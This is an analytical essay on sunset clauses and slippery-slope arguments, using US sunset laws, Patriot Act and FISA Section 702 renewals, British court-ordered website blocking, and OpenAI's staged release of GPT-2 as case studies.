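For 563 years the University of Oxford made students swear never to be reconciled with a man named Henry Symeonis. According to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the university considered dropping the oath in 1651 but refused without clearly explaining why. It dropped the oath in 1827, when Symeonis had been dead for centuries and nobody understood where the oath had come from.

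A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. With one, Oxford could still have kept the oath, but someone would have had to propose renewing it.

An expiry clause matters because it is hard to pass or repeal a law. In the United States, doing either at the federal level normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. When the First Congress debated a tariff law, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single house could block repeal forever. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes that debate and concludes that permanent and temporary laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing.

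That difference can be large. Suppose each of the three has an 80% chance of favoring a law when it comes up again, independently of the others. A permanent law ends only if all three oppose it, which has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A law with a sunset clause survives only if all three favor it, which has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice, the three often belong to the same party and can trade votes, so the real gap is smaller.

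A sunset clause makes loosening easier than tightening, for good rules as well as bad ones. It may also change who gets blamed. Letting a rule lapse is an omission, so omission bias would make it safer for a legislator than voting for repeal. Supporters of an expiring law understand this, so they work hard to present letting it lapse as a deliberate decision.

Gersen's article combines legal history and theory with a case study of laws passed after September 11, 2001. Its oldest argument comes from Alexander Hamilton. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, and Hamilton expected this to force legislators to reconsider the army regularly, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to alert the public.

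Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators may examine a renewal less closely than a new law, and may pass a temporary law they would have rejected as a permanent one. Gersen still recommends temporary laws for newly recognized risks, because legislators will know more about the danger by the time the law expires.

### What expires, and what merely gets reviewed

A sunset clause can apply to an agency, a single rule or a whole statute. When an agency expires, its restrictions may remain, because the legislature can transfer its rules to another agency. When a rule expires, its restrictions end unless the agency reissues it.

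The effect of an expiry date can be clearest in a statute. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semiautomatic "assault weapons" for ten years. Supporters introduced bills to make the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse in 2004. This safety restriction ended even though anyone who let it go risked blame for the next mass shooting. Without the expiry date, it would probably have survived, because Congress would have had to pass a repeal to end it.

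Some laws only require officials to review a rule, and the rule stays in force if nobody reads the review. Other laws set expiry dates but work almost like review, because the legislature renews everything at once. The Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* criticizes a procedure under which legislators need only list the rules they don't want to renew. The Cicero Institute is a think tank that campaigns for sunset laws, but its complaint is fair, because a rule that nobody mentions survives just as it would without an expiry date.

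In 2019, the two houses of Idaho's legislature quarreled and went home without passing the usual bill to renew state rules in bulk, leaving more than 8,000 pages of them due to expire that summer. The governor reissued most of the rules and used the opportunity to drop or simplify many others. The expiry date led to these changes even though the legislature hadn't examined the rules and found fault with them.

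Legislatures can also make expiry depend on evidence. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that the federal government review the costs and benefits of major regulations after they take effect and base their renewal on the results. This would address Gersen's worry about careless renewals if the reviewers are competent and independent.

### Colorado, Texas and the rush to adopt

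Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive state sunset laws in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. The law set expiry dates for regulatory boards and required a review of each board before it expired. In the first round, the state reviewed 13 agencies and abolished three small ones, and the reviews cost far more than the abolitions saved. By the early 1980s, 36 states had sunset laws.

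The enthusiasm faded, and by the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits, according to economist Ryan Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, from Erasmus University, judges that legislatures "simply rubber-stamped" most expiring laws of the period.

Texas kept its 1977 law and has one of the longest records. A commission made up mainly of legislators reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. By the early 2020s, after roughly 500 reviews, Texas had abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, so around four in five reviews left the agency in place.

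That survival rate doesn't show whether legislators rubber-stamped renewals or most agencies were worth keeping. It also leaves out changes to the surviving agencies, whose powers the legislature regularly rewrites through renewal bills. Still, 40 outright closures are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments never remove what they have built.

A deadline also gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used a bill renewing the state medical board and several other agencies to force a special legislative session. He wanted the session for unrelated bills, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a Mercatus Center study, argues that bargaining over renewals is useful because it lets the legislature limit the governor's influence over agencies. But nobody was seriously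 arguing that Texas should stop licensing doctors, so the fight produced no information about whether the medical board was doing its job.

Two years later the legislature failed to agree on a bill to continue the state plumbing board. Plumbers who had trained for years to get a license learned that the licensing law would soon expire. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board alive until 2021 with an executive order that cited the recovery from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in 2017. This kind of uncertainty harms people even when the legislature eventually renews a rule that has a sunset clause. The governor's order also shows that an official can sometimes get around an expiry date.

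### Do sunset laws reduce regulation?

Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, compared all 50 states to see which kinds of review were associated with less regulation. They looked at who reviewed rules, what the reviewers had to consider, and whether rules came up for periodic review or expired. Sunset provisions were "by far the most effective" means of restraining state regulation. Requirements to estimate a rule's effect on the state budget, or to present cheaper alternatives, also seemed to help somewhat. Who did the reviewing made little difference. A later version, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, published in *Public Finance Review*, reached the same ranking.

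Earlier studies give less reason for confidence. Sobel and Dove cite research on 28 states that found little sign that any review procedure affected how many rules the states made. Another study, of 48 states, found that only review by the legislature had a significant effect. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because a state whose voters dislike regulation is more likely both to pass a sunset law and to regulate lightly anyway.

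Sobel and Dove worked at universities, but their 2012 paper was published by the Mercatus Center, which generally favors deregulation. Their measure of success fits that outlook, because they asked whether regulation fell. Like a count of federal rules, that measure doesn't separate useful rules from pointless ones. The finding is evidence that sunset clauses can counter the accumulation of rules, but much weaker evidence that they remove the right ones.

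### The claim of a 27% rise in income

*An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), a more recent study in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, attributes very large economic gains to sunset laws. Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt followed the states from 1963 to 2022 and separated three kinds of sunset that earlier research had lumped together: sunsets for agencies, sunsets for rules, and sunsets led by a governor, as in Idaho. Quandt's summary reports that adoption was associated with a rise of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, in real output per person within ten years. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60% for agency sunsets.

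Quandt is the Cicero Institute's chief economist, and Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which makes software for analyzing regulations. Both employers stand to gain if states adopt more sunset laws. That doesn't make the result wrong. A journal published it, and anyone can check the calculations because the data and code are public. But the number needs a close look regardless of where Quandt and Jones work.

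The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that hadn't. If adopters grew by 30% and the others by 20%, the law's estimated effect is 10 percentage points. This works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law.

A gain of 27% over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American output per person grew by about 2% a year over the whole period, so the typical adopter would have had to more than double its growth rate for a decade. Quandt says the gains taper off after about five years. If most of the 27% came in those five years, the extra growth was closer to 5 points a year.

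The national figures make this even harder to believe. National output per person rose by about a quarter during the 1980s. If the states with sunset laws held two-thirds of the population, and the laws raised output per person in each by 27% over the decade, they would have raised the national figure by about 18%. Without them, it would have grown by only about 6%. No other evidence suggests that abolishing minor state boards produced most of the country's growth in the 1980s.

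Oil is a more likely explanation for part of the gain. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas all passed sunset laws in 1976 or 1977, and the price of oil more than doubled in 1979 and 1980. An oil boom raises a state's measured output whatever its legislature does, and this boom faded after a few years, as the estimated gains did. Unless the comparison fully adjusted for oil, its estimate of the effect of sunset laws would include gains from the boom.

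Quandt's caveats support the same conclusion. Some groups of adopting states showed small or negative effects. When Jones and Quandt left out states that had no good match among the others, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", which they take to mean that a subset of states drove the largest estimates.

Jones and Quandt had only four states in which to study sunsets on individual rules. Tennessee, where a new rule expires within a year unless the legislature renews it, did best. They compared it with a weighted blend of other states that had followed a similar path before Tennessee adopted its law in 1991, and estimated a gain of about $3,000 per person. This estimate is more modest, but it rests on one state, and the method can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that helped Tennessee after 1991, such as the growth of its car industry. Results for New Hampshire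 and Utah were inconclusive, and Idaho's reset was too recent to judge.

The 27% figure is not credible as the effect of sunset laws, but the pattern over time is easier to accept. Jones and Quandt think that agency sunsets clear out a backlog in the first rounds of review and then do little, because the worst agencies are gone and the others have learned how to survive. This fits what happened in many states after the 1970s. It also suggests that a sunset clause might clear out old restrictions once without preventing new ones from accumulating.

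### Do expiry dates help restrictions to pass?

A sunset clause could even increase the number of restrictions. Opponents may accept a restriction because it is temporary, but if the legislature then renews it routinely, it is in effect permanent. Research on the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 suggests that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass. But sponsors choose which bills get a sunset clause, so it is hard to tell from comparing bills whether the clause itself helped them pass.

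Underhill and Ayres tested this in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022). In fall 2019, they randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on either drug overdoses or the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Each version had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and either no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of the law's results.

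The clauses didn't raise support overall, but they did raise liberals' support for conservative laws. Liberals who read about a clause were also more likely to think the sponsors meant well and that a future Congress would fix the law if it failed. Conservatives gave the sponsors of liberal laws slightly more credit for good intentions, but their support didn't change. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and the other doesn't.

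The average result is more reliable than the partisan one, because only about 90 people read each of the 18 versions, and splitting them into liberals and conservatives makes the groups smaller still. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing to trade, whereas a legislator can demand a sunset clause in exchange for a vote. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that an expiry date makes any law more popular, but it is weaker evidence on whether one can win over the last few votes in Congress.

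Underhill and Ayres cite the tax law Republicans passed in 2017 as an example. Many of its tax cuts were due to expire by the end of 2025, which lowered the law's official ten-year cost from about $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics predicted at the time that Congress would extend the cuts. In 2025, Congress made most of the cuts for individuals permanent.

### The Patriot Act

The USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law that President George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, is the best-known case of an emergency measure with an expiry date. The House passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, which reassured some members who had doubts. These provisions gave powers to the government rather than banning what citizens may do, but legislators faced a similar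 risk in ending them, because anyone who let them lapse could expect to be blamed after the next attack.

Congress did not renew the provisions until March 2006, after an intense debate and short extensions. It then made 14 of the 16 permanent. Legislators can remove an expiry date as easily as they can extend it, and once the date is removed, the provision is as hard to repeal as any other.

Of the two provisions that remained temporary, one allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, Section 215, allowed orders for business records. Congress set them to expire on the same schedule as a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. It extended all three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011, once as part of a defense spending bill. The last of these extensions ran for four years.

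In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency had been using Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Many legislators who had voted for renewal said they had never understood this. A federal oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress had held the regular votes Hamilton described, but most of the people voting lacked the facts they needed.

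The next deadline had more effect. The powers lapsed briefly on June 1, 2015, and the law that restored them a day later ended the NSA's bulk collection and extended the powers to December 2019. The deadline let members of Congress who wanted to end the program refuse to renew the other powers until it ended, although Congress could have ended it without a deadline.

After one more short extension, all three powers expired on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a renewal, but the Senate wanted changes and approved its own version in May, 80 to 16. President Donald Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, then threatened a veto. House leaders canceled their vote, and Congress dropped the renewal.

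The reasons for the powers had weakened by then, since the NSA had already shut down the narrower phone-records program that replaced bulk collection. But the powers ended because a deadlock blocked their renewal before the sunset clause took effect. Under a permanent law, the same deadlock would have left them in place. Even after the lapse, investigators could keep using the powers in cases they had already opened.

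### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, matters more to the intelligence agencies. It lets them require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

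The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that every renewal of Section 702 has set a new expiry date, and that Congress has changed the law mainly when renewing it. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Proton, which sells encrypted email. Congress did write the FBI's internal approval rules into the law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The new law can't explain the whole fall, because the FBI had begun tightening its procedures earlier, when it knew a renewal vote was coming. Pressure before a deadline can therefore restrain a power even if Congress keeps renewing it.

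The 2024 law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. That month the House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), but a day later Congress passed only a 45-day extension.

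Then the bargaining spread to other subjects, and, as with the Texas medical board, much of the argument had little to do with whether the law was working. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats said they would not support any extension while Pulte was in line for the job. Trump also linked renewal to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026).

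Supporters of renewal said publicly who would be responsible for a lapse. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, on the increased risk to American forces. The House rejected another extension on June 11 anyway, and Section 702 expired the next day for the first time since 2008.

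The lapse is weaker evidence than it seems that politicians will dare to loosen a security measure, because collection didn't stop. A court approves the program for a year at a time, and an approval stays valid even if the law behind it expires. The latest one runs until March 17, 2027, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. Members of Congress who voted no could therefore expect the agencies to miss nothing before then. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found no rush in Congress to restore the law.

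The benefit of carrying existing approvals forward is that companies that hand over data know they must still comply and are still protected by law from lawsuits, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) points out. But because the program keeps running, nobody learns how much the country would lose without it.

After the November elections, supporters tried to renew the law before the new Congress met in January. One Republican senator proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that if members waited, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Demand Progress and 26 other groups objected on November 12 to including the renewal in a bill that members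 could hardly vote against. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long sought a warrant requirement, said that real reform had never felt so close (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

Attaching a renewal to a defense bill largely cancels the effect of a sunset clause. Supporters still have to act, but opponents can block the renewal only by voting against the whole bill.

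Congress had not renewed Section 702 by early December 2026. If it does nothing before March 17, 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Members who vote against renewal close to that date in March will risk much more blame than they did in June.

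## Slippery-slope arguments and the British internet filter

A restriction can also grow by spreading to new material. People often cite this risk when opposing a restriction that seems harmless in itself, and Britain's internet filters are a well-documented test case. In 2004 the telecoms company BT launched a filter called Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 the English High Court ordered BT to use Cleanfeed against a website that helped people find pirated films. Three years later the same judge, Richard Arnold, ordered BT and four other internet providers to block shops selling fake Cartier jewelry and Montblanc pens.

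### From child abuse images to pirated films

Arnold (2014), in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, describes how the filters work. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, compiles a list of web addresses that contain child abuse images, updates it twice a day and sends it to internet providers in encrypted form. BT's filter, Cleanfeed, first checks whether the requested server hosts anything on the list. If it does, a second stage compares the exact page address with the list and blocks the request only if they match, so other pages on the server stay reachable. BT paid a six-figure sum for Cleanfeed, and by 2006 Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin were using their own filters with the same list.

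The piracy case began with Newzbin, which charged members for help finding and reassembling films posted to Usenet, an old network of discussion boards. In 2010 the High Court found that Newzbin was infringing the film studios' copyright on a large scale, and the company went into liquidation. Eleven days after it closed, unidentified people opened an almost identical site called Newzbin2, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *High Court orders ISP to Block Access to Infringing Website*. The studios couldn't reach the new operators, who were abroad, so they asked the court to make BT block the site. They relied on section 97A of Britain's copyright act, which lets the High Court issue an order against a provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright.

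*NewzBin2* (2011), a law journal's report of the case, summarizes BT's arguments against the application. BT maintained that its customers, not BT, were using Newzbin2 to infringe copyright, and that it had no knowledge of particular infringements. It also argued that a block would violate free expression, that users could easily get around it, and that one successful application would bring a flood of others. Arnold rejected all of these arguments. He did "not anticipate a flood of such applications" because they took money and effort, and he expected copyright owners to save them for the worst offenders.

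Cleanfeed's existence made the order easier to grant. One digest of the ruling, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, says that BT had proclaimed its ability to stop other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it. As Fieldfisher notes, BT's admission that blocking was feasible and fairly cheap also counted when Arnold considered whether the order was proportionate. BT had estimated that the block would cost about £5,000 to set up and £100 for each later update, a small fraction of what the filter itself had cost.

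Cleanfeed shaped the wording of the order. The draft in *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), stated that BT would comply if it used "the system known as Cleanfeed". The final version, in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), covered only customers whose service already ran through Cleanfeed. Arnold ordered BT to use its existing filter without requiring it to extend the filter to other customers.

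### From films to counterfeit jewelry

BT didn't appeal, and after 2011 the providers stopped opposing such orders and only negotiated the wording. The court decided most of the later applications without a hearing. Going by the orders Arnold lists, film studios, record companies and the Premier League had obtained blocks on 41 websites by October 2014, and three pending applications covered 36 more.

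Some blocks cut off sites they were not aimed at. In August 2013 BT and Virgin cut off the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days, because it shared a server address that the Premier League had told them to block. That December, Sky blocked the image-sharing site Imgur while carrying out an order against a piracy site.

The Cartier case extended blocking from copyright to trade marks. Richemont, which owns Cartier and Montblanc, wanted the five main providers to block six websites that sold counterfeits. British law had no equivalent of section 97A for trade marks, so the providers argued that the court had no power to act. Arnold held that the High Court's general power to grant injunctions, which is much older than the internet, was broad enough.

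The existing filters mattered here too, because Arnold observed that the providers already had the technology and had bought much of it to block child abuse images or offer parental controls. One more order would therefore cost them little. He also had evidence that hadn't existed in 2011. Visits to blocked video-piracy sites had fallen by 71% in Britain while rising by 28% in the rest of the world. Many British users had moved to sites that weren't blocked, but total traffic to the leading piracy sites had still grown much less in Britain (11%) than elsewhere (51%). To that extent, the courts widened blocking for a respectable reason, since they had tried it and it seemed to work.

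The providers replied that the cost of a single order was the wrong measure. Richemont alone had identified about 239,000 potentially infringing websites and confirmed 46,000 of them. Arnold called this a powerful point and said it caused him considerable concern. He granted the orders anyway, "after some hesitation", but added a sunset clause that would end the blocks after a set period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue them or the court ordered it. The copyright orders had all been open-ended. Arnold also required the page shown at a blocked site to name the company that had obtained the block and to tell users that they could ask the court to lift it.

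SCL's *Blocking Injunctions and Trade Marks* (2016) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2016. By then, Richemont had won a second set of blocks, described in Stobbs's *High Court Grants Blocking Injunction* (2016). In 2018, the providers won on costs when the UK Supreme Court held in *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) that, because a provider is legally innocent, the company that wants a block must ordinarily pay the reasonable cost of carrying it out.

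BT was right that the first order would lead to many more. More than 500 websites had been blocked by court order, at least twelve times the 2014 figure, according to a comment on the 2018 ruling excerpted in vLex's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corpn v Newzbin Ltd* (2010). But 500 is few compared with the 46,000 confirmed sites that sold copies of Richemont's products. The studios' lawyer estimated that an unopposed application cost around £14,000 per website, so blocking them all would have cost Richemont some £640 million.

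### Where the extension stopped

Every site the courts targeted in these cases was breaking the law, and somebody had to bring evidence against each one to a judge. The providers did begin to filter lawful material such as pornography and gambling, under pressure from a government that had threatened to legislate, but only for households that chose the filter. In 2014, the share of new customers who had chosen it ranged from 4% at Virgin to 36% at TalkTalk.

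The government also abandoned one extension, a separate scheme for blocking piracy sites in the Digital Economy Act 2010. Ministers announced on 3 August 2011, six days after the Newzbin2 ruling, that they would not bring it into force. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had advised them that the scheme wouldn't be effective. Piracy sites could still be blocked, since the courts had just shown that they could order it under the older law.

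The Online Safety Act 2023 went further by letting Ofcom ask a court to block services that break the act, which can include pornography sites that fail to check their users' ages. The limit to unlawful content has therefore held only formally, because Parliament can change what is unlawful.

### Measuring a slope

A slippery-slope argument holds that a step should be rejected because it makes a later, worse step more likely. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out its parts: a first step that is acceptable in itself, a bad end point, and a reason why taking the first step makes the end point more likely. If the first step is already objectionable, its opponents can object to it directly and don't need a slippery-slope argument.

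The philosopher David Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, adds that the end point must be a future decision, reached through intermediate decisions. A warning that drunk driving raises the risk of a crash is not a slippery-slope argument, because nobody decides to crash. Anyone who makes a slippery-slope argument therefore assumes that people will choose badly later.

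*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) considers an obvious objection to slippery-slope arguments, which is that we can take the good step now and refuse the bad one when it comes. Part of the answer is that someone else may be making the decision by then. BT chose to build Cleanfeed, but a court decided whether it would be used against Newzbin2.

The strength of an argument like this can be written down. Let q₁ be the chance of the bad end if the first step goes ahead and q₀ the chance if it doesn't. Let D be the harm the bad end would do, and G the benefit of the first step. The argument succeeds if

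(q₁ − q₀)·D > G.

Suppose four further steps lie between the first step and the bad end, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the one before it has happened. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the bad end is less likely than not, even though each step is likely to follow the one before it.

Even 41% overstates the first step's effect, because the same four steps might happen without it. If each would then have a 70% chance, the bad end would have a 24% chance anyway, and the first step would add only 17 percentage points. Suppose the bad end would do five times as much harm as the first step does good. At 41%, the expected harm is about twice the benefit, and the step looks not worth taking. Counting only the 17 points it adds reverses that conclusion, because the expected harm falls to about 0.85 times the benefit.

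People who make slippery-slope arguments rarely subtract q₀, and the blog The Incidental Economist argues that almost nothing is left after subtracting it. Its example comes from the dispute over the 2010 American health reform, when opponents said that if Congress could make people buy insurance, it could make them buy broccoli. The blog argues that if Congress ever did both, the same motive would have led to both laws, and the first would not have contributed to the second.

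The same objection applies to Cleanfeed, and it has some merit. Ministers added Section 97A to the copyright act by regulation in 2003, the year before BT launched the filter, to carry out a 2001 European directive. So the legal power to block piracy sites did not come from Cleanfeed. The later orders did not depend on filters for child abuse images either. By 2014 only BT and Virgin were using the same system for both purposes. Sky had spent a six-figure sum on a separate system, Hawkeye, solely to carry out copyright orders, and TalkTalk used one it had bought for parental controls.

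British courts would therefore probably have blocked piracy sites even if BT had never built Cleanfeed, though perhaps later and after a harder fight over costs. If the chance by 2014 was 90% with the filter and 75% without it, the filter added 15 percentage points. These numbers are guesses, but a q₀ near zero is hard to defend. Piracy blocks alone could not have made Cleanfeed a mistake, because a few days without the *Radio Times* is a small harm compared with the benefit of blocking child abuse images. To argue against the filter, an opponent in 2004 would have needed to point to a much worse outcome, such as the blocking of political speech.

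The Incidental Economist still goes too far in concluding that slippery-slope arguments are rarely, if ever, good. A shared motive and a causal link can both be present. The studios wanted Newzbin2 blocked for reasons unconnected with child abuse, but they got their order more easily because the filter already existed.

### How one step leads to another

To estimate the difference between q₁ and q₀, we need to know how the first step could affect later ones. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, is the fullest catalog of the ways one decision can make another more likely, even among people who clearly see that the two are different.

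The simplest mechanism is that one policy lowers the cost of the next. A government that wants to confiscate guns must first find out who has them, which may be too expensive to attempt. If it has already registered every gun for some other purpose, it has the list, and people who opposed confiscation only because of the expense may now support it. *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog where Volokh later serialized the article, advises legislators and voters to ask how a proposal would change the cost of later ones.

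Lowered cost fits Cleanfeed best, since Arnold cited the existing technology in 2014 and BT had estimated in 2011 that another block would cost little. But a lower cost is also a good reason to do more of something. If blocking Newzbin2 was worth £5,000 but not £500,000, the court was right to wait until it cost £5,000. The extension is a bad outcome only for people who wanted the first use of the filter and would reject the second however little it cost.

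The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling works against this mechanism by making trade-mark owners pay for the blocks they want. The filter is as cheap to run as before, but internet providers and their customers no longer bear that cost.

A second mechanism is a change in attitudes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Cleanfeed may have accustomed the British to internet providers blocking things. The 2014 judgment offers little support for this, because its reasoning is based on legal powers, costs and effectiveness. The providers stopped resisting after 2011, but a company that has lost a test case has good reason to avoid more legal fees, whatever it thinks of blocking.

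Precedent explains more of what happened after 2011. Schauer discusses a court that allows criminal juries of six. Someone might accept six and still object that the court has claimed the power to decide how large a jury must be. Schauer treats this objection as distinct from a slippery-slope argument, but Mayo replies that it is one, because people object to the power mainly out of fear of how a court will use it next. Mayo seems right, and the piracy orders illustrate this. Once Newzbin2 had established that a court could make a provider block a site, the next applicants had only to show that the site they wanted blocked was similar.

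Volokh's third mechanism is tolerance of small changes. People have limited attention and don't bother to fight minor changes, so a series of them can add up to one they would have resisted. The copyright orders look like this from outside, since each one adds a few more sites and hardly anyone goes to court to object. Richemont asked Arnold to judge its application on its own, but he refused, saying the effect of one order could not be separated from the effect of the others. The sunset clause came out of the same concern, though he still granted the orders.

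Political momentum explains this case poorly. Momentum builds when winning one vote makes a group look stronger and attracts money and supporters, which makes the next vote easier to win. But the record companies and Richemont needed a judge's agreement, not a majority. Piracy blocking depended on politicians only under the Digital Economy Act, and there the government gave up its power.

### Vague boundaries

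Many people explain slippery slopes by vagueness. Suppose a court allows the punishment of certain slurs. It may be unclear whether a milder insult counts, so a judge includes it, and a later judge compares a still milder insult with that one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes how rules expand through borderline cases in this way. Agoraphilia's *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent* (2005) adds that the end result can be radically different from the original case, and that nobody could have reached it without the rulings in between.

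Schauer accepted that a vague rule is easier to stretch than a precise one. But vagueness alone cannot explain why a rule moves in one direction, since a judge can also read an unclear rule narrowly. Schauer therefore thought that anyone who warns of a slippery slope should supply evidence about how people are likely to behave, and that many people who give such warnings exaggerate.

Vagueness played no part in the step from blocking child abuse material to blocking piracy, because nobody confused the two, but it mattered more within copyright. Films and television programs made up about 70% of what Newzbin2 offered, and BT argued that the studios had no right to ask for a block on the other 30%. Arnold ordered BT to block the whole site. Some later applications concerned sites that were "substantially focussed" on infringement, and people can disagree about how much is substantial. If blocking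 ever spreads to general-purpose sites that host some pirated material, it will probably be through wording like this.

Psychologists have tested what makes slippery-slope arguments convincing. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, ran three experiments on how people move the boundary of a category. The more similar the start and end of a slope were, the more likely people were to put both in the same category, and the stronger they found the argument. People also responded to how probable each step seemed, according to a summary of the work in *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025). Other researchers found in 2016 that listeners are more persuaded when the argument matches what they know of the speaker's beliefs.

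Corner and colleagues take their results to mean that accepting some slippery-slope arguments can be rational, because if people really do reclassify similar cases, allowing one makes the next more likely. That is a fair defense, but similarity is a poor guide when the first step leads to the next by lowering its cost. A warning in 2004 that a filter for child abuse images would end up blocking pirated films would have been correct, but it would probably have struck most people as weak because the two have almost nothing in common.

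### Slopes in both directions, and when the argument fails

Schauer also pointed out that the other side can nearly always make a slippery-slope argument too. BT warned that blocking Newzbin2 would lead to many more orders. The studios could have answered that refusing the order would lead every pirate site to move abroad, until copyright had no force online. Critics of AI companies' filters on biology and hacking warn that blocking will spread to ordinary science, and a defender can say that each risky answer a company allows makes the next one harder to refuse. Weighing these warnings against each other requires estimating both risks. If a restriction adds 5 percentage points to the chance of one bad outcome and removes 5 from the chance of an equally bad one, the two arguments cancel out, and the decision depends on the restriction's immediate harms and benefits.

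A firm stopping point defeats the slippery-slope argument because it keeps q₁ close to q₀, however tempting the later steps are. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes voters who like a proposal but oppose it for fear of what it will lead to, so that everyone loses its benefits. A credible limit would also help the first step's supporters by winning over these voters. But the limit has to bind whoever makes the next decision. Section 97A's restriction to copyright looked like such a limit until Arnold found that the court could use its general powers instead. An expiry date like the one he added is a weaker stopping point, since it forces a new decision without determining its outcome.

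The argument also fails if people make each later decision independently of the first. A decision is independent here only if it would have come out the same way without the first step, and separate hearings don't guarantee that. The court considered every blocking application separately and on evidence, but Cleanfeed had already made it easier to grant them, and after 2011 each judge could rely on the earlier orders.

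Finally, there may be no mechanism by which one step leads to the next. The Incidental Economist remarks that the American government's power to tax income would in theory let it take 100%. It has no reason to, so nobody treats a modest income tax as the start of that slope. The step from blocking piracy to blocking political speech in Britain is less clear-cut. The filters could already block a newspaper as cheaply as they blocked Newzbin2, but no law lets anybody ask a court for such an order, and Parliament would have to pass one.

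## Temporary limits on GPT-2 and Gemini

A company can call a restriction temporary or experimental without saying when it will end. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abuse or send spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong.

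Withholding a model is blunter than a content restriction, because outsiders get no answers from it at all. But loosening either one carries much the same risk of blame. If spammers had started using GPT-2, everyone would have known that OpenAI released it.

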